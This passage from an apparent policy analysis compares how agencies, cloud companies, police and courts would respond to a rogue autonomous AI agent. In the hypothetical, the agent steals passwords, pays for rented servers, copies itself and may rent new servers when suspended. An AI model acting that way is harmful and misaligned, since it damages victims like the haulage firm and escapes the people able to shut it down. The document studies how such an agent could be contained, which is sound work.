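| One hour | Who is told? | CISA, which calls the NCSC and its German counterpart, the BSI | CISA, which alerts NIST's AI centre | The cloud companies, if the firm contacts them itself |
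| | Who decides? | CISA chooses what to request; each cloud company chooses whether to comply | The AI centre, with almost no evidence | Each cloud company for itself |
| | Who can switch it off? | The three cloud companies | The three cloud companies | The three cloud companies |
| One day | Who is told? | Police in all three countries; other cloud companies | AISI and the model's developer | Police in all three countries |
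| | Who decides? | The three agencies agree on joint requests | The AI centre and AISI judge the danger and what to look for | Courts, on requests for customer records |
| | Who can switch it off? | Any cloud company that hosts a copy | Any cloud company that hosts a copy | Any cloud company that hosts a copy |
| One week | Who is told? | Legislators and the public | Everyone who uses the model | Victims, if police have found the operator |
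| | Who decides? | CISA and its counterparts, on ending the emergency | The AI centre, on whether it is safe to end it | A court, on who pays |
| | Who can switch it off? | Any cloud company that hosts a copy | Any cloud company that hosts a copy | The operator too, if police have found one who still has the passwords |

In the first hour, the cybersecurity agency has a clear advantage over the AI centre, which would have little to contribute until someone has examined the disks. The three cloud companies should suspend the agent's servers at the same time, because an agent that loses one server may use its remaining money to rent another. CISA can't order them to do this, but it can send all three requests within minutes of one another. Without an agency, the haulage firm would have to explain the problem to three complaints desks, including one in Frankfurt.

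The model's developer can't help stop the agent, since it released the weights. In the second half of the European exercises, an open-weight rival to FlowGPT appeared with few safety constraints, and the governments lost the leverage they had over FlowGPT's developer. International negotiations were also too slow. Chatham House, the London think tank, recommends procedures that international organisations can start in an emergency without waiting for states to agree. No such procedure exists for this agent, so responders would have to rely on the working relationship among CISA, the NCSC and the BSI.

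The responders have more time than they might think, because the agent has to pay for its servers. If each copy needs two chips, which rented for $5 to $8 an hour per pair in May, three copies cost $360 to $576 a day, or about $2,500 to $4,000 a week. The agent can add copies only as fast as it finds money to run them. If the stolen passwords let it into machines with suitable chips, money no longer limits its growth. At the illustrative rate of one new copy per copy every two days, three copies would become about five after a day and about 100 after a week.

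By the end of the first day, the specialists matter more. If the cloud companies have kept the disks, investigators can read the agent's instructions and notes. They may find that somebody told it to steal passwords, in which case this is misuse and the police should lead. Or they may find that it had an innocent task and turned to theft when it ran short of money. In that case, AISI or the AI centre is much better placed than CISA to find out whether the same model would also steal while working for honest users. Neither needs to delay the suspension while it investigates.

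A week later, only holding the operator liable gives anyone a reason to pay the haulage firm for its clean-up. Police may trace the customer through the cryptocurrency payments, but if they find nobody, the firm pays for its own repairs. An operator who had started the agent and forgotten about it would be a fair test of Martin's principle. He would presumably hold them liable, as he would a parent who had stopped watching a small child.
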